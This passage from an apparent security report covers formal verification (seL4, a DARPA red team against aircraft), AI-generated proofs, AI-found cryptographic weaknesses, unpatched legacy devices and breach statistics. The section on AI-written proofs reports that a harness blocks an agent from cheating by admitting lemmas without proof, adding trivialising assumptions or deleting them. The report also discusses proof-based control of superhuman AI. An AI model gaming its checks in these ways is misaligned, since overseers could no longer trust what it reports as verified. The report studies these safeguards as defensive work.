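3. The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* never exceeds *n*, it must equal *n*, so the program has copied all *n* bytes.

If OpenSSL's heartbeat code had used this function, with the sender's stated length as *n* and the real length of the text as `source_size`, the programmer would have had to prove that the stated length never exceeds the real one. Because a sender can supply 5 bytes and state 60,000, the proof would succeed only if the code discarded every such message, which would prevent Heartbleed. The faulty patch that discards only messages with stated lengths above 1,000 would pass its tests, but the proof would fail.

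Some proofs need much less work than this. Rust's compiler automatically proves a fixed set of properties about memory. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that Infer, a tool that Facebook built, checks a proposed change in under ten minutes but proves only that the code is free of two kinds of mistake. The strongest kind of proof, full functional correctness, shows that a program does everything in its specification. In 2017, such proofs required experts, usually with doctorates, and could handle programs of about 100,000 lines.

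### The seL4 kernel

The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel, which is the part of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine. It shares out memory, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may use, so a flaw in it can expose everything else on the computer.

Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the seL4 kernel, first verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design and a lot of new research. This first proof showed that the C code always follows the specification, so the kernel never crashes, reads past the end of an array or uses memory after freeing it.

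The proof still relied on the compiler to translate the C correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that removed this assumption by showing that the compiled program matches the C. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rights, so a program can't change data without permission, and that it can keep information from leaking between programs that should be separate.

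All this cost little speed. seL4 needs 227 processor cycles to pass a message one way, and a comparable unverified kernel needs 206. It cost a great deal of labor, however. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several verified programs:

| Program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
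| An authentication function from OpenSSL | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
| RockSalt, a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11. The team spent another nine person-years on its tools. If other code needed as much proof work per line as seL4, proving the 100 million lines that Bradley and Sastry want to translate into Rust would take 110,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide.

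Old code is probably even harder to prove correct. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing programs, because experts have to work out what the code was meant to do, and its programmers didn't write it with a proof in mind. They recommend writing the program and its proof together, and verifying only the parts on which everything else depends. DARPA tested the second approach on aircraft.

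### A red team against a helicopter

DARPA's HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) replaced much of the software in a small quadcopter and in Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people. A red team of professional penetration testers then attacked the aircraft. They had all the source code and design documents, and they had six weeks for each of at least the first three rounds.

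| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Wireless access | They took control of it in flight |
| Phase 1 | Wireless access | They could not break in |
| Phase 2 | Also full control of a Linux system on board | They wrecked the camera software but could not affect the flight |
| Phase 3 | A disloyal maintenance worker, and a camera that arrived with malicious code | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted area |

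The Phase 1 result is weaker evidence for proofs than it looks. The original quadcopter had no security, and the new software ignored any message that did not come from an authenticated sender. An unverified program with the same feature might also have kept the red team out.

Phase 2 tested the proofs more directly. One of the quadcopter's computers kept it stable and in flight, and a separate mission computer communicated with the ground. The mission computer ran seL4, which kept the verified, security-critical code in one partition and an unverified Linux system in another. The researchers gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. The seL4 proofs implied that the red team could not get out of that partition, and it didn't, even when it attacked during a flight. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world*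 (2019) describes a similar attack on the Little Bird helicopter in flight, by rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

The trials left out several kinds of attack. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the wireless tests excluded physical access. Jamming could still cut off the quadcopter, since the team had proved only that it acts on valid messages that reach it. The proofs also would not protect against someone using the operator's stolen credentials. The red team worked before AI could search for flaws, though even a better search would find no memory errors in properly proved code.

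DARPA focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many machines at once, while physical attacks take far more resources. It hoped that military contracts would require proofs and that manufacturers would then use what they had learned to make products such as pacemakers. In June 2025, eight years after Fisher and colleagues published the results, DARPA (2025) announced that the US Air Force would adopt the approach.

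### Proofs written by AI

AI can reduce the labor of writing proofs without making them less reliable, because the proof checker rejects a faulty step whether a person or a language model wrote it. For the same reason, a proof can protect users against an AI author they don't trust. Nobody has to review the proof, whereas a person has to review an AI patch because it can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

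Two computer-checked proofs in mathematics show how much AI can now write. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, a goal mathematicians had been working toward for years. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October, the company Axiom Math released a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians had originally proved in roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by its staff wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published arguments.

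The Fermat proof has 27 times as many lines as seL4's, but this comparison overstates what the AI achieved. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours with a seventh as many lines and a third as much model output. They had help, including 47 lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) from the first run. Both mathematics teams also had human proofs to follow, and Fermat's theorem takes one sentence to state. A new program has no published proof, and its specification may run to thousands of lines.

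There is also direct evidence from software. Researchers have tested automatic provers on theorems from real verification projects since at least 2019, and Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list the results:

| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | 13,137 | 12.2% |
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 | 40.4% |
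| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| ProofCoop | 2026 | about 11,900 | 33.0% |
| Aria (Kan and colleagues) | 2026 | 4,257 | 100% |

These systems attempted different theorems, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Aria's theorems were probably harder. They come from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs in which several tasks share memory at the same time. Proving one lemma in Iris can take an expert days. Aria also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had managed only about one in eight.

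Most earlier systems told the model how to build a proof, for instance one step at a time. Aria gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and lets it choose how to prove it. If Coq's checker rejects the proof, the agent sees the error and tries again, up to 30 times. The surrounding program also stops the agent from cheating by marking a lemma as accepted without proof, adding an assumption that makes it trivial, or deleting it.

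Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard library. Rust's compiler can't check the unsafe blocks in that library, so researchers had earlier proved by hand that ordinary code can use them safely. An AI that can write such proofs could write them for other libraries too. Bradley and Sastry see translation into Rust as a step toward formal verification, since the compiler already guarantees memory safety outside unsafe blocks.

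People had already chosen the lemmas for Aria and put them in a useful order, which is a large part of the work. They had also published proofs of most of the lemmas, and the model may have seen these in training. Aria's perfect score therefore does not mean that AI can verify any program unaided.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a new proof that one stage of CertiCoq, a verified compiler, is correct. Human experts had taken several months to prove a similar stage correct, and one of them had tried this proof but given up for lack of time. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proof of about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, using the earlier proof as a template. People gave advice in plain English but wrote none of the proof. The model also found a counterexample showing that part of the old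 method would not work for this stage. The main theorem covers only programs that eventually finish.

Results on operating systems are less advanced, and writing a working system is still easier for AI than proving one correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) used an seL4 theorem to show why language models struggled with operating-system proofs, then helped them with rule-based repairs and a search through many possible proof steps. In *OSFoundry* (2026), agents built a complete operating system from written specifications. The system starts up and passes its tests, but the agents did not prove it correct.

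If AI did all the proof work on a project like seL4, the labor would fall from 13 person-years to about two. Somebody would still have to decide what the program should do and check that the specification matches that decision.

### What a proof can miss

Suppose a server stores each incoming heartbeat message in the same 64-kilobyte area of memory. A programmer calls the verified copy function but gives the size of the whole area as `source_size`, instead of the length of the new text. Every copy stays inside the area, so the proof succeeds. But a sender who sends 5 bytes of text but claims to have sent 60,000 still receives whatever earlier visitors' messages left there. Rust would not prevent this leak either. To rule it out, the specification has to require that the reply contain only the sender's own text.

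Log4j is a worse case. Its programmers meant it to look up addresses that appeared in the text it logged, so they might well have written the lookup into a specification, and a proof would then have confirmed that the dangerous feature worked. According to seL4's website, users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

AI does not remove this problem, because a model that writes the specification can also get it wrong. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that a checked proof in AI-written mathematics depends heavily on how the theorem is phrased, and that it often takes a human expert to tell whether the phrasing is right. Reading a specification is much less work than reading a proof 48 times as long as the code, but few people can do it.

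A proof also relies on assumptions about the parts of a system it doesn't cover. seL4's proof assumes that about 600 lines of assembly code are correct and that the hardware behaves as described. An attacker may also learn a secret through a side channel, such as the time a calculation takes. If the specification covers only a program's output, a password check can meet it and still reveal how many characters of a guess were right, by taking slightly longer for each correct character.

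The compiler CompCert shows how such assumptions fail in practice. John Regehr and colleagues used random test programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part, which its developers later verified, and in its description of the hardware. The testers found none in the verified part after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent part. seL4's developers still run tests, partly to check code that their proof assumes is correct.

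The unverified part of a system can also hold what an attacker wants. The red team destroyed the quadcopter's camera software, but this hardly mattered because the aircraft could fly without it. If a company ran its customer database on the Linux side of the same arrangement, however, an intruder could copy every record without attacking seL4. A verified kernel can stop the break-in from spreading, but it protects the records only if the company can separate them from the weak code.

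### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Proving that a program carries out encryption correctly doesn't prove that the encryption is secure. RSA, a widely used method, is safe only as long as nobody can quickly find the two large prime numbers behind a public key. Mathematicians believe this is hard but haven't been able to prove it. If somebody found a fast way to find the primes, even a verified RSA program would leave its users exposed.

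On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program would not remove them, but they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

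They did not name the algorithms. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who attended a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (the other common family of methods) was affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries break an algorithm or only show that it is somewhat weaker than people thought.

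The remedy is to replace the algorithms. The US standards agency NIST has already approved "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built a large enough one. These use different mathematics, and the companies report that the new weaknesses don't affect them. On December 2 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. Switching can't protect data they have already collected. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the NSA's advice. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

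The post-quantum replacements also rest on unproved assumptions. Anthropic has reported theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. One is ML-KEM, which the NSA has announced no plans to abandon. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method that no production system used. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can replace one algorithm with another, and not rely on any single one.

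Replacing a weak algorithm removes a flaw that many systems share, but it protects only the machines that receive the change. Delaying the replacement could also undermine other repairs. Many devices check a digital signature before installing an update, so an attacker who could forge the signature could pass off malicious code as a fix.

### Provably safe systems

In a 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to control AI much more capable than people. Under their proposal, AI would write software together with a proof that it meets requirements set by humans, and computers would run only software that has such a proof. Nobody would have to understand how the AI found the program or the proof. The guarantee would hold even against a superhuman attacker, because no attacker can do what is mathematically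 impossible.

This reasoning is sound for the copy function, because no intelligence, however great, can make it read past the end of an area if the code that uses it respects the precondition and the hardware works. The 2026 results also support their prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce, which seemed far from certain in 2023.

The argument is weaker for whole systems, because an attacker can look for a false assumption instead of a flaw in the code. A very capable AI might be unusually good at this. AI models found the weaknesses in deployed cryptography, and a proof that treated those algorithms as unbreakable would have been valid but misleading. Stating every assumption and keeping the list short would help, as Tegmark and Omohundro could reply, but nobody can prove that a list of assumptions about the physical world is complete.

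Fisher and colleagues strongly supported formal methods, but in 2017 they doubted that anyone would ever verify all software to the level of seL4. One reason was the labor, which AI has made much less of an obstacle. Another was that some companies care more about releasing a product quickly. A company that changes its website every week may never specify exactly what the site should do, and without that specification an AI has nothing to prove.

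## Legacy and embedded systems

Patching code, translating it and proving it correct all produce a better version of a program, but that version protects a machine only after somebody installs it, and on some machines nobody ever will. A legacy system is software or equipment that is still in use after its makers stopped supporting it, or that its owners find too costly or risky to change. Many legacy systems are embedded in products such as routers, pumps and cars.

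### Why some systems never get a fix

No census of these systems exists. The best counts come from different years and measure different things, and one device can belong in several rows.

| What prevents the repair | Example | Best available count |
|---|---|---|
| Support has ended | PCs too old for Windows 11 | About 500 million (Dell's estimate, 2025) |
| No practical way to update | Cameras and video recorders with Xiongmai electronics | About 500,000 online in 2016 |
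| Source code is lost | Microsoft's Equation Editor | None |
| A change would void a certificate | Aircraft software | None |
| The plant cannot stop | Nuclear reactors | More than 90 in the United States, but no count for plants in general |
| The owner does not know what is there | Devices in US government agencies | 7 of 22 agencies met all inventory requirements in 2026 |

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Owners can extend support temporarily, so fewer than 500 million PCs are entirely without updates.

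Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer, supplied the electronics for cameras sold under many brands. The cameras had a built-in password that owners could not change, and in 2016 a malicious program called Mirai used such passwords to take over devices and flood large websites with traffic. To remove the password, an owner had to find new firmware (the software built into a device) and install it by hand. Even when a device has an update channel, updates can fail. Hardening Lab's *Dispatch 007*, a small security newsletter, warned in May 2026 that some Dell, HP and Lenovo machines made before 2018 mishandle updates to their start-up software. Installing new security certificates on one of them could leave a server hard to recover.

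In 2017 Microsoft fixed a 17-year-old flaw in Equation Editor, a part of Microsoft Office for typing formulas. Engineers at the security company 0patch compared the old and new files and concluded that somebody had edited the compiled program directly, which suggests that Microsoft no longer had usable source code. Two months later, after researchers had found more flaws, Microsoft removed Equation Editor.

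Regulators approve an aircraft's software together with the aircraft, so the manufacturer has to show that a change is safe before airlines may install it. Security certificates can also delay repairs. The company wolfSSL sells a version of its encryption code certified under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. The certificate covers only particular versions, so a buyer who must use certified code may have to wait for a repaired version to be certified. But owners sometimes exaggerate this obstacle. The US regulator of medical devices has said for years that manufacturers usually don't need its approval for a change that only improves security.

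American nuclear reactors usually shut down only to refuel, every 18 to 24 months. A software patch that can be installed only while the reactor is off may have to wait almost two years if it is released just after a shutdown.

The last row of the table comes from GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office on networked devices such as building controls and laboratory equipment. Agencies were supposed to have an inventory of these devices by September 2024. Two years after the deadline, 15 of the 22 had one, 11 were keeping it up to date and 10 had recorded everything required, such as each device's software version. An agency without that information can't tell whether a newly published flaw affects its devices. Even a complete list of devices and versions usually leaves out the libraries inside the firmware.

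### CVE-2026-5194, from the library to the device

wolfSSL is also the name of the company's main product, a small open-source library, written in C, that encrypts connections. wolfSSL's *About Us* lists cars, phones, routers, printers and credit card scanners among the products that contain it. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found a critical flaw in the library.

When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate signed by an authority the device trusts. wolfSSL did not properly check the size and type of the data behind that signature, so it could accept a forgery. An attacker able to redirect or intercept the connection could then pose as the bank. This was a logic error, so a faithful translation of wolfSSL into Rust would have kept it.

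Four groups had to act before a device was safe:

1. **The library's makers.** Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the flaw's entry in the company's ledger, records that wolfSSL received and acknowledged the report on March 26, the day Claude found the flaw. wolfSSL released the fix on April 8, and Anthropic published the details on June 2. The same release fixed 21 other CVEs, and wolfSSL advised all users to update.
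2. **The people who package the library.** Many device makers assemble their firmware with a build system, which collects the necessary open-source parts. Two of these, OpenWrt and Buildroot, had the fixed version by June, but two releases of a third, Yocto, did not, according to Mind's *CVE-2026-5194*, a page kept by a consultancy for embedded software. In August Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* listed the fix for version 12 of that Linux system, but versions 11 and 13 were still vulnerable.
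3. **The device makers.** Each has to build new firmware, test it on every model and publish it. In late May Hardening Lab knew of no firmware advisory about the flaw from Ubiquiti, Netgate, Fortinet or any other major maker of network equipment.
4. **The owners.** Somebody has to install the firmware and restart the device, unless the maker or an internet provider does it remotely.

The first step took only 13 days, probably because wolfSSL has paid staff. Debian's maintainers called the flaw a "minor issue", perhaps because few programs in Debian use wolfSSL, so their slowness may not have endangered many people. The missing advisories are harder to interpret, because a manufacturer may never have used the vulnerable settings, or may have included the fix in a routine update without mentioning it.

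No one has published a figure for the share of devices that have updated, and producing one would be difficult. Researchers could measure how many servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed by sending each one a message and looking at the reply. The wolfSSL flaw mostly affects devices that connect to other machines, so a researcher would have to get each device to connect to a test server. wolfSSL also keeps its customers' names secret unless they have made their use of the library public.

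A manufacturer can keep copying an old library into new products for years, and buyers can't tell. In 2005 the makers of RomPager, a small web server built into home routers, fixed a serious flaw and gave the new version to manufacturers. In 2014 the security company Check Point found at least 12 million devices online that still had the flaw, including some new ones.

The same chain began again in October 2026 with GoAhead, another web server for embedded devices. *TLS Flaws Found in GoAhead Web Server* (Kovacs, 2026) reports three flaws in the server, which is used in hundreds of millions of devices. One flaw lets a device accept revoked certificates, and another may expose some encrypted sessions.

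### The claim of billions of devices

Anthropic wrote that billions of devices use wolfSSL but gave no source. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* made the stronger claim that the flaw was "impacting 5 billion devices".

The number seems to come from wolfSSL, whose own wording varies:

| Where the claim appears | What wolfSSL claims to secure |
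|---|---|
| Its company page | Over 5 billion connections |
| Its page on connected devices | Over 1 billion active connections |
| An older text on the website of the software company Qt | Over 2 billion applications and devices |

The second claim is from wolfSSL's *Internet of Things (IoT) Security* and the third is from Qt's *Embedded TLS Library*. None of the three pages explains how the company counted. The number of connections differs from the number of devices, since one phone can have several connections open at once and a sensor may connect only once a day.

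Many devices that contain wolfSSL don't have this flaw, which affects only versions from 3.12.0 up to the April fix, and only if the manufacturer switched on a particular combination of signature methods. A notice on Openwall (2026), a site that carries security mailing lists, advises updating builds that use this combination to check certificates. The 5 billion figure is the company's uncorroborated total for all uses of its library, so the number of vulnerable devices is smaller by an unknown amount.

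There is little sign that attackers are using the flaw. GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation as of April. In October a statistical model called EPSS put the chance of an attack in the next 30 days at about 0.3%, lower than for four-fifths of the flaws it rates. But EPSS is trained on attacks that people detected, and few people would notice a forged certificate inside a printer.

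### Volt Typhoon's router network

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American power, water, transport and communications companies. US agencies believe it wants to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. A connection from China to a water company's network would look suspicious, so the group sent its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices.

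The routers formed what researchers call the KV botnet, a network of machines that one operator controls remotely. The hackers connected through one of these routers, so the water company saw that router's internet address, an ordinary American one, perhaps from the same region. Blocking the address would do little good, because the hackers could switch to another router.

Most of the hijacked routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Their owners had little reason to replace them, because the routers still worked and the damage fell on others. The group didn't need any particular router, so it would still have had plenty even if most owners had bought new ones.

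In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to clean up infected routers in the United States without asking their owners first. It tested its commands on the same router models, then sent them through the botnet's own control system. The commands deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and blocked their connection to the machines that controlled the botnet. The Justice Department announced the operation in January 2024 and said it had not affected the routers' normal functions.

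The operation left the flaws in place because there was no manufacturer's fix for the FBI to install. Restarting a router also removed the FBI's block and exposed the router to reinfection. In November 2024 the research company SecurityScorecard reported that the botnet was back and had, within 37 days, compromised 30% of the Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers the company could see online. Only replacing the routers would have permanently deprived Volt Typhoon of them, but the cleanup probably set the group back several months, which may be worthwhile if governments can repeat it cheaply.

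Other states use the same method. CISA, the FBI and Britain's cybersecurity centre warned in CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) that state hackers use unsupported routers and firewalls to enter networks and stay there. Jamison reports in *NSA, Partners Issue Advisory Warning of Russian Cyber Actors Targeting Routers* (2026) that the NSA and its partners published advice in July on protecting routers from Russian state hackers.

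### How long old flaws stay in use

Hospitals are a common example of slow patching. Jen Roberts, an official at ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, said in 2025 that patching software in health care takes 491 days on average. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes the figure but gives no method or source for it.

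The 491-day average is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated and how widely patching times varied. If an unpatched machine were equally likely to get the fix on any day, an average of 491 days would mean half the machines were still vulnerable after 340 days. The average would also be 491 days if nine machines in ten were patched in 30 days and the tenth after almost 13 years, but then only a tenth would still be vulnerable after 340 days. Machines that never get a fix have no patching time, so an average that leaves them out makes hospitals look faster than they are. The figure supports the claim that hospitals are slow, but it shouldn't be used in calculations.

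When there is no fix, the flaw lasts as long as the equipment. Suppose that equipment stays in use for *L* years on average, and that an old device is no more likely to be retired in a given year than a new one. A constant fraction 1/*L* of what is left then disappears per year, and the share remaining after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*L*)

| Average life | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
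|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 29% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 15 years | 72% | 51% | 26% |
| 30 years | 85% | 72% | 51% |

An average life of four years might suit office laptops, and 15 or 30 years might suit machinery in a factory or power station.

Retirement isn't completely random, because equipment wears out. The opposite assumption is that every device lasts exactly *L* years. If device ages were evenly spread, 67% of the 15-year equipment would then be left after 5 years, 33% after 10 and none after 15. The two assumptions give fairly similar results for the first few years and then diverge. Some real equipment probably lasts longer than the second assumption allows, since some people keep a router until it breaks.

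The model also assumes that each replacement lacks the flaw. The new routers with nine-year-old copies of RomPager show that this isn't always so.

In either version, replacement is far too slow to help during the few months that defenders are ahead of attackers with open-weight models. In six months, random retirement would remove 3% of equipment with a 15-year life and 12% of equipment with a 4-year life.

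### Protecting equipment without a fix

BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices*, a security advisory, recommends isolating old devices that may never receive the wolfSSL fix. An isolated device accepts connections only from a few trusted machines, or has no network connection at all. Isolation also protects against undiscovered flaws, and owners can do it without the manufacturer's help. It suits a pump controller that only has to communicate with one control room, but a home router can't be isolated this way because it has to connect a house to the internet.

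Isolation also tends to erode. A supplier asks for remote access to do maintenance, or a manager wants production figures on a phone, and somebody adds a connection that never appears on the network diagram. Even complete isolation from the internet isn't always enough. Stuxnet, probably carried on USB sticks, reached Iran's centrifuge controllers, which had no internet connection.

If a device has to stay connected, its owner can put a filter in front of it to block known attacks. This works well when the attack has a recognisable form, such as a heartbeat message that states a false length. The wolfSSL flaw is harder to filter because the latest version of the encryption protocol hides certificates from a filter that only watches traffic. The filter would have to decrypt the connection and check the certificate itself, and many embedded devices have no setting that permits this.

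Firewalls can also give attackers a way in, so putting an old one in front of an old pump may make matters worse. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency order from September 2025, required US agencies to examine their Cisco firewalls because attackers were exploiting two flaws in them. One flaw let attackers run code on the firewall remotely, and the other helped them gain higher privileges. Agencies had to disconnect the firewalls that Cisco no longer supported.

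AI might repair some programs whose source code is missing. A model would have to work out what the compiled program does, find the faulty instructions, and replace them without disturbing the rest. People can do this by hand, as Microsoft did with Equation Editor, and DARPA's Assured Micropatching program was developing tools for it before today's models existed. Models have improved at working out what compiled programs do, which is one of the tasks in the AI Security Institute's tests.

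AI agents are likely to make more mistakes when patching these devices than when repairing source code. Many of the patches in Team Atlanta's study were wrong even though the agents had the source code and a set of tests, and an abandoned device may come with neither. Many devices also accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or refuses to sign, even a correct patch can't be installed unless somebody finds a way around the signature check, which would let attackers install their own firmware too.

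*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a program that Anthropic began with 11 companies in October 2026 to bring Claude to the people who defend industrial systems. An AI model could help a plant's engineers list their equipment, find unneeded connections and test a patch on a copy before the next shutdown. Small utilities are short of the skilled labor these jobs take. But AI can't bring the shutdown forward or supply a manufacturer's signature.

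### Orders and product laws

Governments can make owners replace equipment sooner. In February 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-02, which requires US federal agencies to replace "edge devices" (firewalls, routers and similar equipment at the boundary of a network) that their manufacturers no longer check for flaws or fix. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to record which of the devices on CISA's list they had. They have a year to remove those whose support had already ended and 18 months to deal with the rest.

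In the model, an order like this shortens *L*, the average life of the affected equipment. Cutting *L* from 15 years to 5 would reduce the share still in use after five years from 72% to 37%. The order's deadlines are much stricter than a five-year average, but it binds only federal civilian agencies, not the small offices whose routers Volt Typhoon used. It is also doubtful that every agency can list its unsupported devices, because GAO found missing inventories, though it was looking at a wider range of equipment.

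The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of their products. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, when the main rules apply, a manufacturer that sells a connected product in the EU will have to provide security fixes for as long as people are likely to use it, and for at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. Britain has had a weaker law since April 2024. It bans shared default passwords and requires sellers to state how long they will supply updates, but sets no minimum period.

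The European law should reduce the number of devices that lose support while they still work. How much it helps will depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "likely to use". If a manufacturer offered only five years of fixes for equipment that lasts 15 years on average, 72% of it would still be in use when the fixes stopped. Manufacturers may also ship the same firmware outside Europe, since maintaining two versions costs money.

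The Act will do much less for equipment that people already own. Products sold before December 2027 have to meet its main rules only if somebody substantially modifies them, although manufacturers must report exploited flaws in old products too. No law can make a bankrupt company patch its products. Cars, aircraft and medical devices fall under separate European laws.

### Old code that outsiders cannot reach

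Attackers cannot exploit the flaws in an old controller if they cannot send it anything. Isolation can therefore protect a great deal of legacy code without repairs, and some of the effort that would go into patching obscure equipment may be better spent on disconnecting it.

Isolating old machines helps less if any are missed. If a company has ten, each with a 30% chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is 97%. If isolation cuts each machine's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. But if one machine is missing from the inventory and so isn't isolated, the overall chance is 36%, mostly because of that machine.

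A device can also be exposed even if it accepts no incoming connections. The wolfSSL flaw affects a device when it contacts a server, perhaps to fetch the weather or look for updates, so a firewall has to restrict outgoing connections as well as incoming ones to protect it.

Old machines are easy targets for an intruder who is already inside the network. A company that can't repair them should take particular care to secure the few computers that are allowed to reach them. Those are usually ordinary PCs, which the company can patch, replace or run on a verified kernel like seL4. It then has to secure a handful of repairable machines instead of hundreds of unrepairable ones, although the people who use those PCs can still make mistakes.

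Blocking outside access to a device also protects against attacks that don't need a flaw in its code. According to GAO, attackers disrupted American water companies in July 2026 by changing the passwords on controllers connected to the companies' networks. If the attackers logged in with a default or stolen password, new firmware would not have stopped them, but blocking outside access to the controllers would have.

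## What criminals, states and misaligned AI can do without software flaws

If all the world's software, even in old routers and pumps, became free of exploitable flaws, every exploit would stop working, including the zero-days that intelligence agencies stockpile. But people would still reuse passwords, take calls from strangers and give suppliers access to their networks.

The argument for hardening software rests on two assumptions. The first is that criminals, states and misaligned AI all rely on software flaws. The second is that their other methods of attack are too few or too difficult to make up for losing those flaws. Both assumptions are truer of some attackers than of others.

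### How break-ins begin

The broadest count is in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines data from almost a hundred contributors, including security companies, insurers and police forces. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches it covers, which date from late 2024 to late 2025. Flaws were the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Stolen passwords, the most common way in the year before, fell to 13%. These shares exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

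AI probably didn't cause the change. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI flaw-finding and Verizon blames slow patching. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

Other companies publish figures for the break-ins they investigate. *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026) covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, worked on in 2025, and SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's separate figures for cloud services. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes cases from Talos, the security arm of the network equipment maker Cisco. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) gives figures for ransomware attacks, in which a gang encrypts or steals a victim's data and demands payment.

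| Cases | Exploited flaws | Stolen passwords | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, all breaches except errors and misuse | 31% | 13% | 22% (phishing 16%, pretexting 6%) |
| Mandiant, 2025 | 32% | 9% | 17% (by phone 11%, by email 6%) |
| SecurityWeek, cloud services only, 2025 | 6% | 16% | 38% (by phone 23%, by email 15%) |
| Johnson, July to September 2026 | One-third | Not given | Just over one-third |
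| Beazley Security, ransomware only, July to September 2026 | 28% | 47% | Up to 19% |

Phishing is a message or call that tricks somebody into revealing a password or running a malicious program. Pretexting is a longer deception built around an invented story, such as a call from a fake IT department. Beazley's 19% figure is for malicious programs, most of which arrived through ClickFix, a fake error page that persuades people to paste and run an attacker's command on their own computer.

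The shares differ partly because the companies see different victims and partly because they classify cases differently. Mandiant usually lists a case under stolen passwords if the first sign of an attack is an intruder logging in, so a case would be listed there even if the intruder had obtained the password through a phone call that nobody noticed. Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access that a different group had already gained, perhaps by exploiting a flaw.

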